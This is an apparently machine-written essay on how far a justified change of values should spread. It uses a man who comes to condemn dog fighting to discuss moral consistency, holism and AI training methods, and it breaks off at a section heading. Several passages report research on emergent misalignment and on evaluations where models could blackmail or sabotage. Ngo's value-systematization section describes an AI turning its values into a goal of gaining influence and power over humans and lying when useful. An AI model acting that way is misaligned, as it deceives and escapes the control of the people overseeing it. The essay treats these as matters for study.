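# How Far a Justified Change of Values Should Spread

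## What it means for a change of values to spread

A value revision is a change in what an agent values, or in how it weighs its values against each other. Such a change rarely affects only the case that prompted it. Someone who gives up lying to colleagues may find they have also stopped lying to customers, and a language model trained to be warmer may change in ways that have little to do with warmth. The spread of a revision is the set of cases in which the agent's judgement or behaviour actually changes after it.

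Moral philosophers study how a change of values spreads when they ask what else a person must accept after accepting one moral judgement. AI developers use the term "generalization" when a model trained on one set of examples starts to behave differently on others. Both need to know how far a justified change should spread, and how an observer could tell proper spread from improper spread.

### A man changes his mind about dog fighting

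Suppose a man has tolerated dog fighting all his life. One day he watches a fight and concludes that it is wrong, because the dogs suffer. Until now, he has also had no objection to three other things that go on in his town. A farm keeps pigs in cages too small to turn round in. A neighbour who is tired of her dog leaves it for good at a well-run kennel, where it settles at once without distress. Another neighbour keeps a healthy, contented dog without the licence the law requires. Which of these views should he now change?

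A reason is a feature of a case that counts for or against an act or judgement. His reason at the dog fight was the suffering, so it also applies at the farm if the pigs suffer in their cages. But there could be a defeater, a further fact that outweighs a reason or stops it from counting in a particular case. The philosopher Gunkel allows for one in *Pleasures of the Flesh*, arguing from the wrongness of dog fighting that most consumption of animal products is wrong, except by people who would otherwise go hungry. The man does not need a full theory of animal rights to get from dogs to pigs. DeGrazia (2009), in *Moral Vegetarianism from a Very Broad Basis*, defends a qualified vegetarianism whose only assumption about moral status is that sentient animals have at least some.

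The abandoned dog does not suffer, so the man's reason does not apply to it. The neighbour may still have done wrong, perhaps by breaking a commitment to an animal that depended on her, but that is a different reason, which he would have to reach separately. Levine makes a similar distinction about killing people in *my evolving thoughts on animal rights and welfare*. He argues that instant death adds no suffering to a happy life but still violates a right to life, so that right must differ from the interest in being happy.

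The case of the unlicensed dog resembles dog fighting on the surface, since both involve dogs and breaking the law, but neither of those was his reason.

The reach of a reason is the set of cases to which it applies, whether or not the agent has considered them. The pig farm is within the reach of the man's reason even if he never thinks about pigs. Because reach depends on the reason, an observer who knows only that the man now condemns dog fighting cannot yet say what else he ought to change. If he had turned against dog fighting because the law forbids it, the reach would include the unlicensed dog but not a lawful pig farm. If he had objected to the cruel intentions of the people involved, the farm would probably be outside it too, since a farmer can cage pigs without wishing them harm. Gunkel considers using intention to separate the two practices but rejects it, because it would also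 excuse someone who bought a ticket to a dog fight merely to be entertained.

### How spread and reach can come apart

Let $R$ be the reach of the reason, $D$ the cases in $R$ where something defeats the reason, and $S$ the spread of the change. Excess spread is $S \setminus R$, the cases that changed although the reason does not apply to them. Shortfall is $(R \setminus D) \setminus S$, the undefeated cases within reach that should have changed and did not. Cases that the agent already judged correctly do not count as shortfall. If the man had always condemned beating horses, he has nothing to revise there.

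Assume that the farm has no defeater and that the man has picked up no second reason along the way. His three other views can then move in several patterns:

| Outcome | Caged pigs | Painless abandonment | Unlicensed ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread matches reach | changes | stays | stays |
| Spread exceeds reach | changes | changes | changes |
| Spread falls short of reach | stays | stays | stays |
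| Spread lands on the wrong cases | stays | stays | changes |

Exactly one view changes in the top row and in the bottom row, so counting changed views would give the two men the same score. Yet one of them followed his reason, while the other turned against his neighbour for no reason.

The table leaves out another kind of mistake. Suppose the man condemns a hungry family for eating the farm's pork. This case is within the reach of his change of values, so it is not excess spread. He has noticed the right feature but weighed it badly against the family's hunger.

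### Revision and drift

So far the man has changed his mind for a reason. He might instead have turned against dog fighting because his new friends sneer at it, without thinking about the dogs. A revision is legitimate if the agent makes it because of a reason that bears on the matter, by a process that could have rejected that reason. Value drift is a change in values that isn't supported by any reason the agent accepted.

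On these definitions, the size of a change does not determine whether it is legitimate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, applied the same idea to human users. Its rubric for spotting conversations that distort a user's value judgements explicitly excludes genuine moral learning, in which the user reflects on the AI's perspective and comes to hold the new view as their own. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that an AI system can do harm both by causing illegitimate changes in people's values and by holding back legitimate ones.

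A revision of values can come about legitimately and still spread too little or too far. The man may accept the point about suffering for excellent reasons and never connect it with the farm. His new hostility to the unlicensed owner counts as drift unless he has some other reason for it, even though it grew out of a legitimate revision.

### How training changes a model's values

A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, so that some continuations become more probable and others less. The weights contain no separate entry for "dog fighting" that a developer could rewrite without changing the rest. An adjustment that improves the answers on one topic can also change the answers on many others, so some spread is a normal result of training.

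In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) borrow the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as standards that guide action. They treat a value as a rule that picks one of two available actions in any scenario. By this definition, a model's values have changed when it chooses differently, whether or not it has an inner life.

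Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Developers then have several ways to shape its values:

- **Midtraining** comes after pretraining and before fine-tuning on conversations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models at this point on synthetic documents that discuss a Model Spec, a written description of how the model should behave and why. For the dog case, the documents might be articles explaining why an animal's suffering counts against a practice.
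- **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning these are often conversations in which the assistant behaves as intended, and training makes such replies more probable. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of replies instead, and shifts the model towards the better reply in each pair. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 pairs to train a model on a single value.
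- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own replies. A scoring system grades them, and the weights move towards whatever earned high grades. When the scores come from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences, developers speak of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Developers combine these methods. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe training Anthropic's Claude models first on documents, then on chat transcripts, and then by reinforcement learning. They report that the gains from the documents persisted through the later stages.

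The man in the example could state his reason, but a fine-tuning set often contains only verdicts, without the reasons for them. A thousand conversations in which an assistant declines to help stage a dog fight fit the reason about suffering, the reason about the law, and a mere habit of declining whenever dogs come up equally well. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on examples so often fails to carry over to new situations because the examples don't fully specify the generalization that the developers had in mind.

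Models also help to write their own training material. An explainer by TDWI (2026) describes a method called Constitutional AI. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a list of written principles, and rewrites it, sometimes several times. The final rewrites become training data, so that later answers fit the principles better at the first attempt. In a further phase, the model produces pairs of answers, a separate model judges which fits the principles better, and those judgements train the scoring system for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's 2024 account of how it trained Claude's character, quoted by Willison (2024), describes Claude ranking its own replies by how well they fit a chosen trait. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude now uses the company's constitution, a long statement of the values intended for Claude, to produce several kinds of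 training data, including answers and rankings of answers.

Kutasov and colleagues built a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. As the last step, Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply. The researchers then tested models trained on these conversations in a different setting, where the AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on the full data set reduced the rate of misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% when they left out the final rewrite.

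Most of this seems not to be legitimate revision in the sense above, or not yet. In the critique loop, the model can reject a draft, but the principles stay fixed. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) classes RLHF as a modification from outside for much the same reason, since designers, or a standard they hold fixed, usually govern the change. It calls a change to a system's standards "blind" if the system's own representation of those standards plays no causal part in revising them. Anthropic hopes for something closer to endorsement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that they want to know if Claude comes to disagree with the document after genuine reflection, and that they already collect feedback on it from current models.

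Leaving the whole process to the model would not settle the matter either, because a model's approval of its own revision is weak evidence that the revision was an improvement. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) followed models through long runs of self-modification. Their core value words stayed stable, but a blind judge could not tell GPT-4o's adopted changes from the versions they replaced at any of 20 sampled steps, and it rated GPT-5.1's changes as worse more often than better.

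Even when a model had no chance to reject anything, the developers had some reason for the training, and they often wrote it down. One can work out how far that reason applies and compare the model's behaviour with that.

### Why unexpected breadth looks like a warning

Developers have good reason to be nervous when a small intervention has large effects. Askell and colleagues write that training Claude on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even in the unusual cases where this does not serve the person. The model might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The rule makes sense for people who would benefit from a professional, but the lesson about self-protection would also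 affect many conversations where that reason does not apply.

Researchers have documented worse cases, notably emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour then behaves badly in general. Well-intentioned training can also have harmful side effects. In one of the cases that Liu and colleagues collect, training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and substantially raised their error rates.

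The other worry is that testing is incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues concede that their evaluations cover a finite set of failures and cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. A model that has changed in one unexpected place may well have changed in others that nobody has tested. Askell and colleagues add that training may give a model flawed values it is unaware of, which is one reason they want humans to remain able to correct it. So it makes sense that Kutasov and colleagues watch their large training runs for "unexpected generalization".

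But the same developers also want changes of values to spread broadly, and broad spread appears in the best results as well as the worst. Anthropic says it prefers reasons to bare rules because models need to apply broad principles in situations nobody foresaw. The advice conversations just described succeeded because their effect carried over to settings that looked nothing like them. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which training on specific good traits led to broadly good behaviour.

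An "unexpected" change is one the developers did not predict, possibly because they did not think their own reason through. A team might teach a model that dog fighting is wrong because dogs suffer, and then be surprised when the model criticises pig cages. The surprise is worth investigating, because the model may have become hostile to everything to do with animals, including licences, or it may have drawn a consequence that the team overlooked.

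Convergence, like breadth, is a poor guide to whether a change of values is justified. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different starting values and, in one condition, let them rewrite those values every round. On the ALE-Bench benchmark, the performance gap between the values shrank roughly threefold, with the best and worst performers both moving towards the middle. That effect is sizeable, but it doesn't show whether any agent had a good reason for the changes it made.

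### Three separate questions

To judge the man's change of mind, or a model's, we have to ask whether the reason is good, how far it reaches, and whether the change followed it. A change can follow its reason exactly even when the reason is bad. Suppose the man had condemned dog fighting because he believed that dogs, alone among animals, carry the souls of the dead. He might then object to every injury to a dog and to nothing else, as his reason implies. In the original story his reason is good, but he can still fail to apply it fully by never thinking about pigs.

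The hardest of these to observe is whether the change followed the reason, because agents cannot always report reliably what moved them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes reasoning as explicit thinking in which people let their assessment of their reasons guide them, and cites evidence that people asked to justify their moral intuitions often find nothing to say. The man may cite suffering when in fact the gambling crowd repelled him. A matching verdict can also mislead. A model that criticises pig cages may be responding to the suffering, or it may have learned to respond with disapproval to any question about animals, and its answer about pigs alone will not show which.

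How far a reason reaches can affect whether someone accepts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can reject a moral theory because its implications for concrete cases do not sit well with them on due reflection. The man might see that his reason covers the pigs, find that he cannot believe the farm is wrong, and so come to doubt the reason. That is a respectable way to think, but he can do it only if he has first worked out the reason's reach honestly. If he limits its reach to fit the views he already held, the pigs can never count as evidence against it, and he will never find out whether he really accepts it.

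## Why accepting a reason commits one to other cases

The man who turned against dog fighting may wonder what pigs have to do with it. He changed his mind about one practice, after watching one fight. The usual reply is a short argument:

1. He changed his judgement of dog fighting because of one of its features, the suffering of the animals.
2. The pig farm has that feature as well.
3. No relevant difference separates the farm from the dog fight.
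4. Therefore he should change his judgement of the farm too.

Kumar and May (2019) use nearly the same example in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*. Dana condemns dog fighting and tries to convince Frank that factory farming does similar harm to the animals he eats.

### Testing the premises

The word "because" could refer to what caused the man's change of mind or to the consideration he now accepts. Causes are hard to establish. Psychologists can alter one feature of a case and check whether people's judgements change, but Kumar and May point out that this explains why people respond differently to two cases, not what produced either judgement. The argument only needs the consideration he accepts. If he sincerely holds that the dogs' suffering makes the fight wrong, that belief commits him to whatever follows from it, even if the crowd was the main cause of his change of mind that night. But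 if he mentions suffering only because it sounds respectable, he can drop it under pressure, and the argument will not persuade him.

Whether the farm shares the feature is a question of fact. A man who believes that pigs barely notice their cages can keep his view of the farm without being inconsistent. If he is wrong about pigs, his reason still applies to the farm, but his mistake is a factual one. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), a critique of theories of moral progress, describes one theory that relies on such corrections, in which people first learn what the members of some group are like, or how badly others treat them, and then re-evaluate their moral views. So a judgement can extend to new cases because the agent has learned a fact, with no further change of values.

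The argument depends mostly on the premise about relevant differences. The farm produces food and the dog fight does not, which may be a relevant difference, while the farm's tin roof surely isn't one. Kumar and May imagine Frank discovering that he judges the two practices differently only because dogs are familiar to him and farm animals are not. They treat familiarity as morally irrelevant here, which is itself a moral judgement that no experiment could have supplied. Holists about reasons would add that a feature can count differently in different contexts, so suffering may not weigh the same on a farm as in a dog pit.

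Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Write $J(a)$ for "he judges the dog fight wrong", $J(b)$ for "he judges the farm wrong", and $O$ for "he ought to make it the case that". The premises support

$$O\,\neg\bigl(J(a)\wedge\neg J(b)\bigr),$$

which forbids a combination of judgements. They do not support $J(a)\rightarrow O\,J(b)$, which would require him to condemn the farm. He could meet the requirement by deciding that dog fighting was all right after all. Kumar and May compare the rule against believing incompatible propositions, which obliges a person only to give up at least one of them. To reach the farm, the argument needs another premise: that the man still accepts his reason once he has seen what it implies.

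### Universalizability and supervenience

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that the meaning of moral words commits us to judging like cases alike. He called moral judgements universalizable, meaning that anyone who calls an act wrong must also call wrong any other act with the same universal properties, or else they are misusing the word. Universal properties are those a speaker can describe without naming a particular person, place or time. In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B says that he ought to have A locked up, he must accept that C ought to do the same to him. Presumably B would rather take back what he said about A.

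Universalizability rules out exemptions for particular individuals, so the man cannot condemn his neighbour's dog fight and excuse an identical one merely because it is his own. But it does not require him to extend his judgment from dogs to pigs, because a rule can be universal and still very specific, as Hare stressed. "Never make an animal suffer for fun" and "never make a brown dog fight on a Sunday" are both universal. Someone who applied the Sunday rule to everyone, including himself, would be odd but not inconsistent.

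Universalizability also does not stop people from applying a terrible principle consistently. Hare called such people fanatics, and imagined a Nazi who sincerely accepts that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare later defended utilitarianism, but his defence required more than treating like cases alike. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, an ideal moral reasoner uses superhuman sympathy to take on everyone's preferences, and then maximises their overall satisfaction.

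Supervenience is a thesis about facts rather than words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, moral facts supervene on non-moral ones if the moral facts could not have been different unless the non-moral facts they depend on had been different too. An act of deliberate cruelty done for fun is wrong because it is that kind of act, so it could not have been innocent without being a different kind of act. If $N(x)$ stands for all the non-moral features of a case and $M(x)$ for its moral status, then

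$$N(x)=N(y)\;\Rightarrow\;M(x)=M(y).$$

It follows that if the dog fight is wrong and the pig farm is not, some non-moral difference must explain why, and we can usefully demand that the man identify it. But a dog fight and a pig farm differ in thousands of non-moral respects, so $N(x)=N(y)$ never holds between them, and supervenience alone never requires him to change his view. It is even consistent with a moral difference that depends on how many toes the animal has. Like universalizability, it requires him to point to a difference but doesn't determine which differences are good enough.

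### Moral consistency reasoning

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have tried to describe how people work out which differences matter. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, retells their main example. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed snow-blind at a family's door. They began to nurse him, but the mother realised that hiding him could get them all killed and said they would have to give him up. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The thought of sacrificing Marius repelled them. They could see no morally relevant difference between the cases, so they felt bound to do all they could for Jan.

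Campbell calls the mother's two responses practically inconsistent, because they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same. She had not contradicted herself, since "surrender Jan" and "protect Marius" are about different people. It probably helped that someone else raised the comparison. In two experiments with samples representative of the UK population, *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* found that people spot inconsistency more readily in other people's judgements than in their own.

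Campbell and Kumar's model draws on a common distinction in psychology between fast, automatic, emotional responses and slow, deliberate reasoning. Paulo illustrates the model's steps with an argument by Peter Singer. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond even if it ruins a new suit, but many of them also think they may spend money on luxuries when that money could have fed a starving child abroad.

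1. The fast system responds to each case: there is a duty to save the drowning child, and none to feed the distant one.
2. The slow system notices that the cases are similar but the responses differ. It may suggest a difference, such as distance. If distance in itself stirs no moral response, the person feels the inconsistency as unpleasant.
3. That feeling motivates the person to resolve the inconsistency.
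4. The person either revises the less tenable response or proposes another relevant difference.
5. To test a proposed difference, the person imagines new cases without it, and the process starts again.

Someone might say, for example, that the passer-by at the pond is the only one who can help, whereas many people could feed the starving child. Singer answers by adding other people around the pond who are doing nothing. If the passer-by still has a duty to wade in, the number of possible helpers was not the relevant difference. The man could test his own excuses in the same way. If he says dogs are special because they are our companions, he can imagine a fight between feral dogs that have never known a human. If he condemns that fight just as strongly, companionship does not explain why he excuses the farm.

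Kumar and May give the reasoning a formal schema, adapted from an earlier one by Kumar and Campbell:

1. $D$ is the main basis for a person's having two different moral beliefs about similar cases.
2. $D$ is a morally irrelevant difference.
3. So the person is unjustified in holding one or both of the beliefs.

The first premise is empirical and the second is moral. For the pond case, Kumar and May cite experimental work by Jay Musen suggesting that physical distance alone explains why people treat the two children differently. If it does, and if distance is morally irrelevant, people must revise at least one of the two judgements.

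The model is more convincing as an account of good reasoning than as an account of how people actually change their minds. Campbell and Kumar's evidence that consistency reasoning changes opinions comes mainly from order effects in trolley dilemmas, where a person can save five people by causing the death of one. In one experiment, reading first about pushing someone to his death shifted people's ratings of a switch-pulling case by about half a point on a seven-point scale. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* objects that other theories also explain these effects, and that a half-point shift is much smaller than the change of mind involved in concluding that slavery is unjust.

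Paulo accepts the model as largely correct for similar cases, but thinks it covers too little. Moral problems usually arise one at a time, but the model works by comparing two cases, so a person with a single problem has to remember or invent a second and already have some idea of what would make it relevantly similar. The model also doesn't help Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Both options seemed right to him, and he was not treating similar cases differently. Paulo also objects that the method mainly excludes judgements. A person using it learns which judgement to drop, but has no rule for the next case once the inconsistency is gone.

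That last complaint matters most for how far a reason reaches. Marius's mother settled what to do about Jan, but not about the next fugitive, or one who was not Norwegian. Paulo proposes borrowing from the common law, where a court states the rule on which it decided a case and later courts apply that rule. He would have the family state a tentative rule too, roughly that one may put one's family at risk when this is necessary to help someone in unprovoked danger, provided there is a considerable chance of helping without sacrificing the family. Someone else can then examine which cases the rule covers.

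### Three ways out

Once the man sees that his judgements of the dog fight and the farm clash, he can extend his judgement of the dog fight to the farm, find a relevant difference between the two, or give up his reason for judging the dog fight as he did. If he does nothing, Campbell and Kumar think he loses any semblance of having a good reason for either judgement.

Consistency does not favour any of the three. Kumar and May illustrate this with a study of parole judges, who granted about 65% of applications after a meal and almost none just before one. The finding fits equally well with hungry judges being too harsh, as commentators often concluded, and with judges being too lenient after eating. At most, it could show that hunger should make no difference, and Kumar and May add that one study is too little evidence even for that.

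Finding a difference between the cases is often the right response, but it is also the easiest to abuse. Lawyers call it "distinguishing" when a court narrows an earlier rule so that it no longer covers the case at hand. Paulo adopts two constraints on this from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz: the new rule must be the old one with a further condition added, and it must still justify the decision in the original case. The man might narrow "it is wrong to make animals suffer" to "it is wrong to make animals suffer for entertainment". That rule meets both constraints, since it still covers the dog fight, but it no longer covers the farm. "It is wrong to make dogs suffer" meets them too. Raz's constraints prevent the man from dropping his original verdict, but he still has to explain why it should matter that the animal is a dog or that the suffering is for entertainment.

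A person can sometimes give up a reason and keep the judgement it supported. If the man decides that animal suffering does not count after all, he may still condemn dog fighting because it makes the spectators cruel to people. But this new reason commits him to different judgements about other cases. It counts against other brutal spectacles, perhaps including some in which no animal suffers, but probably not against a farm that the public never sees.

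### When an implication counts against the reason

The dominant method in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which Nelson Goodman devised for rules of inference and John Rawls applied to justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. A person looks for principles that explain their considered judgements and extend them to new cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person may revise either one, and they continue until the two agree.

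On this method, a reason's unwelcome implications are evidence against it, though not always strong evidence. Consider three claims:

- **Reason:** suffering like that at the dog fight makes a practice wrong unless something defeats it.
- **Match:** the pigs suffer in that way, and nothing about the farm defeats the reason.
- **Verdict:** the farm is permissible.

At most two of these can be true. If the man assigns them probabilities $r$, $m$ and $v$, coherence therefore requires

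$$r+m+v\le 2.$$

Suppose he starts with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. These add up to 2.4, so he must lower them by at least 0.4 in total. Lowering $v$ extends his judgement to the farm, lowering $m$ amounts to finding a difference or doubting the facts, and lowering $r$ weakens the reason. The arithmetic does not determine which he should lower. In a doctoral dissertation, Fanselow makes the same complaint about reflective equilibrium, which requires a revision when a principle and an intuition conflict but leaves open which of them to revise.

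Kumar and May propose comparing how much independent support each belief has. If Frank has more independent reason to think dog fighting wrong than to think factory farming permissible, he should revise his view of farming. The man might notice that he has never looked inside the farm and that he likes bacon. Both facts make his confidence in the farm weaker evidence against his reason, though neither shows that the farm is wrong.

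Some unwelcome implications still count against a principle after this kind of scrutiny. The principle that one should always act so that the fewest people die implies that one should push a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Many people find this abhorrent. Joshua Greene, a psychologist, has suggested that they are reacting to the use of muscular force, which seems morally irrelevant. Kumar and May reply that force has a substantial effect on people's judgments only in combination with other factors, chiefly whether the agent acts and intends the harm. Harming someone actively, personally and on purpose may well be worse than harming them through an unintended omission, and the law treats battery in a similar way. The abhorrence is therefore still some evidence against the principle.

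A person's stubbornness about a judgement is a poor substitute for this kind of inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that reflective equilibrium favours the moral status quo, since nothing guarantees that the judgements people keep are truer than the ones they give up. It also cites John Woolman, who pressed his fellow Christians to explain how they could believe in the equal worth of every human being and still tolerate slavery. A slaveholder could have restored consistency, without breaking any rule of coherence, by giving up the belief in equal worth.

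If a reason is mistaken, applying it consistently repeats the mistake in every case it covers. The philosopher Daniel Kelly argues that disgust evolved to protect people from disease and works on the principle "better safe than sorry", so it raises many false alarms. If he is right, someone who treats disgust as a moral reason and applies it consistently will condemn many harmless people. Someone who applied it less consistently would do less damage. But the consistent person will also meet more cases in which the reason conflicts with something they are sure of, and so will have more chances to find the mistake.

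Kelly concludes that all moral beliefs driven mainly by disgust are unjustified, but Kumar and May doubt that arguments of this kind can discredit so many beliefs. Influences that shape many kinds of moral belief, such as evolution or emotion, usually turn out not to be clearly defective, while clearly defective ones, such as the order in which someone hears the cases, usually have only a small effect. Kumar and May therefore prefer to challenge selected pairs of judgements. Accepting a good reason still commits someone to the other cases it covers, but their point suggests asking for more evidence when one argument would overturn a large part of someone's values.

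### Value systematization

So far the man has kept his reason and asked where else it applies. He might go further and see several of his values as instances of a single broader one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this *Value systematization* in an essay of that name. He defines it as an agent learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, more broadly scoped values. He compares it to the way physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

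In Ngo's account, an agent that systematizes its values balances simplicity against conservatism, which means preserving its existing values and goals, much as a scientist balances simplicity against fit with the data. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximizing welfare. It gives clear answers where the old intuitions gave none, but its followers must accept conclusions that most people reject. Milder examples include extending concern for the people around you to a far wider circle, or uniting many separate worries about harm to nature into an environmentalist outlook.

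One can read this as improvement, since it resembles the search in reflective equilibrium for principles that explain and extend particular judgements. If the man also objects to beating horses and neglecting cats, he may realise that the animals' suffering was his reason in each case. He can then apply that reason to pigs without first seeing a farm. Ngo describes versions of this for AI systems too. For example, an AI that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might systematize these values into benevolence towards other agents.

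The same process could make an AI dangerous. Ngo expects early training to leave a system with some values that people approve of and others that they reward by mistake. A system that values emotional connection with humans and appearing trustworthy might systematize these into a goal of gaining influence over humans. Curiosity and a liking for more tools might become a desire for power over the world. The old behaviour could continue for some time, but the system would now treat it as a means to the new goal. Ngo compares this to a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its results, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He thinks the change would be hard to predict or detect because new situations may trigger it.

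Both readings describe an agent that moves from narrow values to a broader one, so breadth cannot distinguish them. What matters is whether the broad value was the reason for the narrow ones. Let $R_1,\dots,R_n$ be the reaches of the agent's original reasons and $R^*$ the reach of the new value. The cases in

$$R^*\setminus(R_1\cup\dots\cup R_n)$$

are new territory. If the man objected to beating horses because it hurts them, concern for suffering explains his old judgement, and this gives him some ground for trusting it in new cases. Influence over people often accompanies friendship, but it does not explain what was good about the friendship. An agent that treats the two as the same has found a simpler description of its past behaviour, and the reasons it had for that behaviour do not support what it goes on to do in the new territory. By the definitions used here, that is value drift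 unless some further reason supports it.

Ngo agrees that the idea is very speculative. People have a strong urge to systematize their morals but rarely their taste in food, and he suspects that AI systems may systematize their values much less than humans do. He also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which values narrow. An AI that wants resources might end up wanting only money if it is then trained only in settings where money is the sole resource. It is also not obvious why a preference for simplicity should outweigh the values it would simplify. Someone who loves two friends may find it convenient to work for the prosperity of their whole country, but still care about the country only for the friends' sake.

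## Where a general reason stops applying

The man went from objecting to the dog fight to objecting to the pig farm by assuming that suffering counts against the farm because it counted against the fight. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects this kind of inference. He holds that a feature that counts against one act may be irrelevant to another, or may even count in its favour, a view he calls holism about reasons. If he is right, a change of values that stays narrow may already have spread as far as it should.

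Dancy uses holism to argue for moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on a suitable set of principles. Generalists think it does.

### How a feature can change sides

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy starts with an example about evidence. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe it is blue. It is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even a weak one outweighed by stronger evidence.

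He finds the same pattern in reasons for action. The illegality of an act usually counts against it, but can count in its favour if the act is a protest against a law that interferes in private life. A promise usually gives you a reason to keep it, but may not if you have already promised not to keep your next three promises. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but his sweat is hardly a reason to do it.

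People's enjoyment is normally a point in favour of an event, such as a village fair. But most people who condemn dog fighting would say that the crowd's pleasure counts for nothing, or makes the fight worse, rather than that it is a small point in the fight's favour which the dogs' suffering outweighs.

*Turning on Default Reasons* (McKeever and Ridge 2007) discusses an example from Mark Lance and Margaret Little in which the pain of an athletic feat is part of the achievement and so counts in its favour. It is hard to think of a similar example for caged pigs, who have not chosen their pain and achieve nothing by it. So the example shows that suffering can sometimes count in favour of what causes it, but it gives the man no reason to think that it does on the farm.

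Dancy also argues that the burden of proof is on those who deny holism about moral reasons. If reasons for belief and everyday reasons for action vary with context, moral reasons would need a logic of their own to stay constant, and nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones. This makes holism a natural starting point, but we can't infer from it how often a given moral reason fails. Holism is only the view that reasons can vary with context, so it is compatible with some features counting the same way in every case.

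### Enablers and disablers

When a feature is a reason in one case but not in another, some other fact makes the difference. Dancy insists that this other fact need not be a reason itself. If you freely promise to help a friend move house, the promise is your reason to help. It might have given you no reason if someone had forced you to make it, but the absence of force is not itself a reason to help. It is an enabling condition, a fact that has to hold for something else to be a reason. A disabling condition stops something from being a reason. Other facts only make a reason stronger or weaker, and Dancy calls these intensifiers and attenuators.

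The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with a joke. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it. A receptive audience enables that reason, an overly sombre mood intensifies it, and the remark's offensiveness may disable it.

Some enabling conditions apply to every reason for action. McKeever and Ridge give ability as an example, since no fact can be a reason for you to do something you cannot do. If the man cannot free the pigs, their suffering is not a reason for him to free them, although he may still judge that the farm is wrong. An observer who looked only at his behaviour would not see that his judgement had changed.

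### Counting and winning

A reason can also be outweighed in a case where it still counts. In 1930 the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross held that features such as keeping a promise always count in an act's favour, but that other features can outweigh them. Dancy calls principles of this kind contributory. They identify what counts but don't settle whether an act is right or wrong overall. Under an absolute principle, by contrast, every act of a certain type is wrong overall.

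Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, give examples of the two ways a reason can fail. In the first, you are on your way to meet Emma for lunch when you see your friend Max drowning in a canal. Your reason to rescue Max outweighs your reason to meet Emma, though that reason remains. In the second, Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and then you learn that he cannot reliably tell birds from other things. This gives you no evidence that Tweety isn't a bird, but it undercuts Eric's testimony, which no longer supports the conclusion that Tweety is one. Both kinds of fact are defeaters in the sense used here, but they have different consequences for how a change of values should spread.

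A revision can be complete and correct without changing the verdict when something else outweighs the reason. Take the hungry family who eat the farm's pork. Suppose, artificially, that the considerations have numerical weights, and that the man objects to a meal when the animal's suffering outweighs the family's need for the meat. He gave suffering a weight of 0 before the dog fight, and now he gives it 5.

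| Case | Weight of the need for pork | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family has no other food | 8 | acceptable | acceptable |
| The family has plenty of lentils | 2 | acceptable | wrong |

In the first case his verdict stays the same, as it should, but the margin has shrunk from 8 to 3. Someone who asked him only about that case would conclude that his values had not changed. To see the change, they would have to ask about a family that needs the pork less.

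A reason that has been undercut no longer counts at all. If the crowd's pleasure is undercut as a reason in favour of a dog fight, a larger and happier crowd brings the fight no closer to being acceptable. This suggests a rough test for undercutting, which is to strengthen the reason, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the judgement shifts at all.

The table adds and subtracts weights, but particularists doubt that reasons combine so regularly. Selim Berker argues that this doubt creates a problem for particularists themselves, because if no finite formula takes us from the reasons in a case to a verdict, it becomes unclear what it means to say that a feature "counts in favour" of something. The man doesn't need exact sums, but he needs some regular connection between what counts and what he should conclude. Without one, no verdict could show that he had ignored a reason.

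### Reasons that count by default

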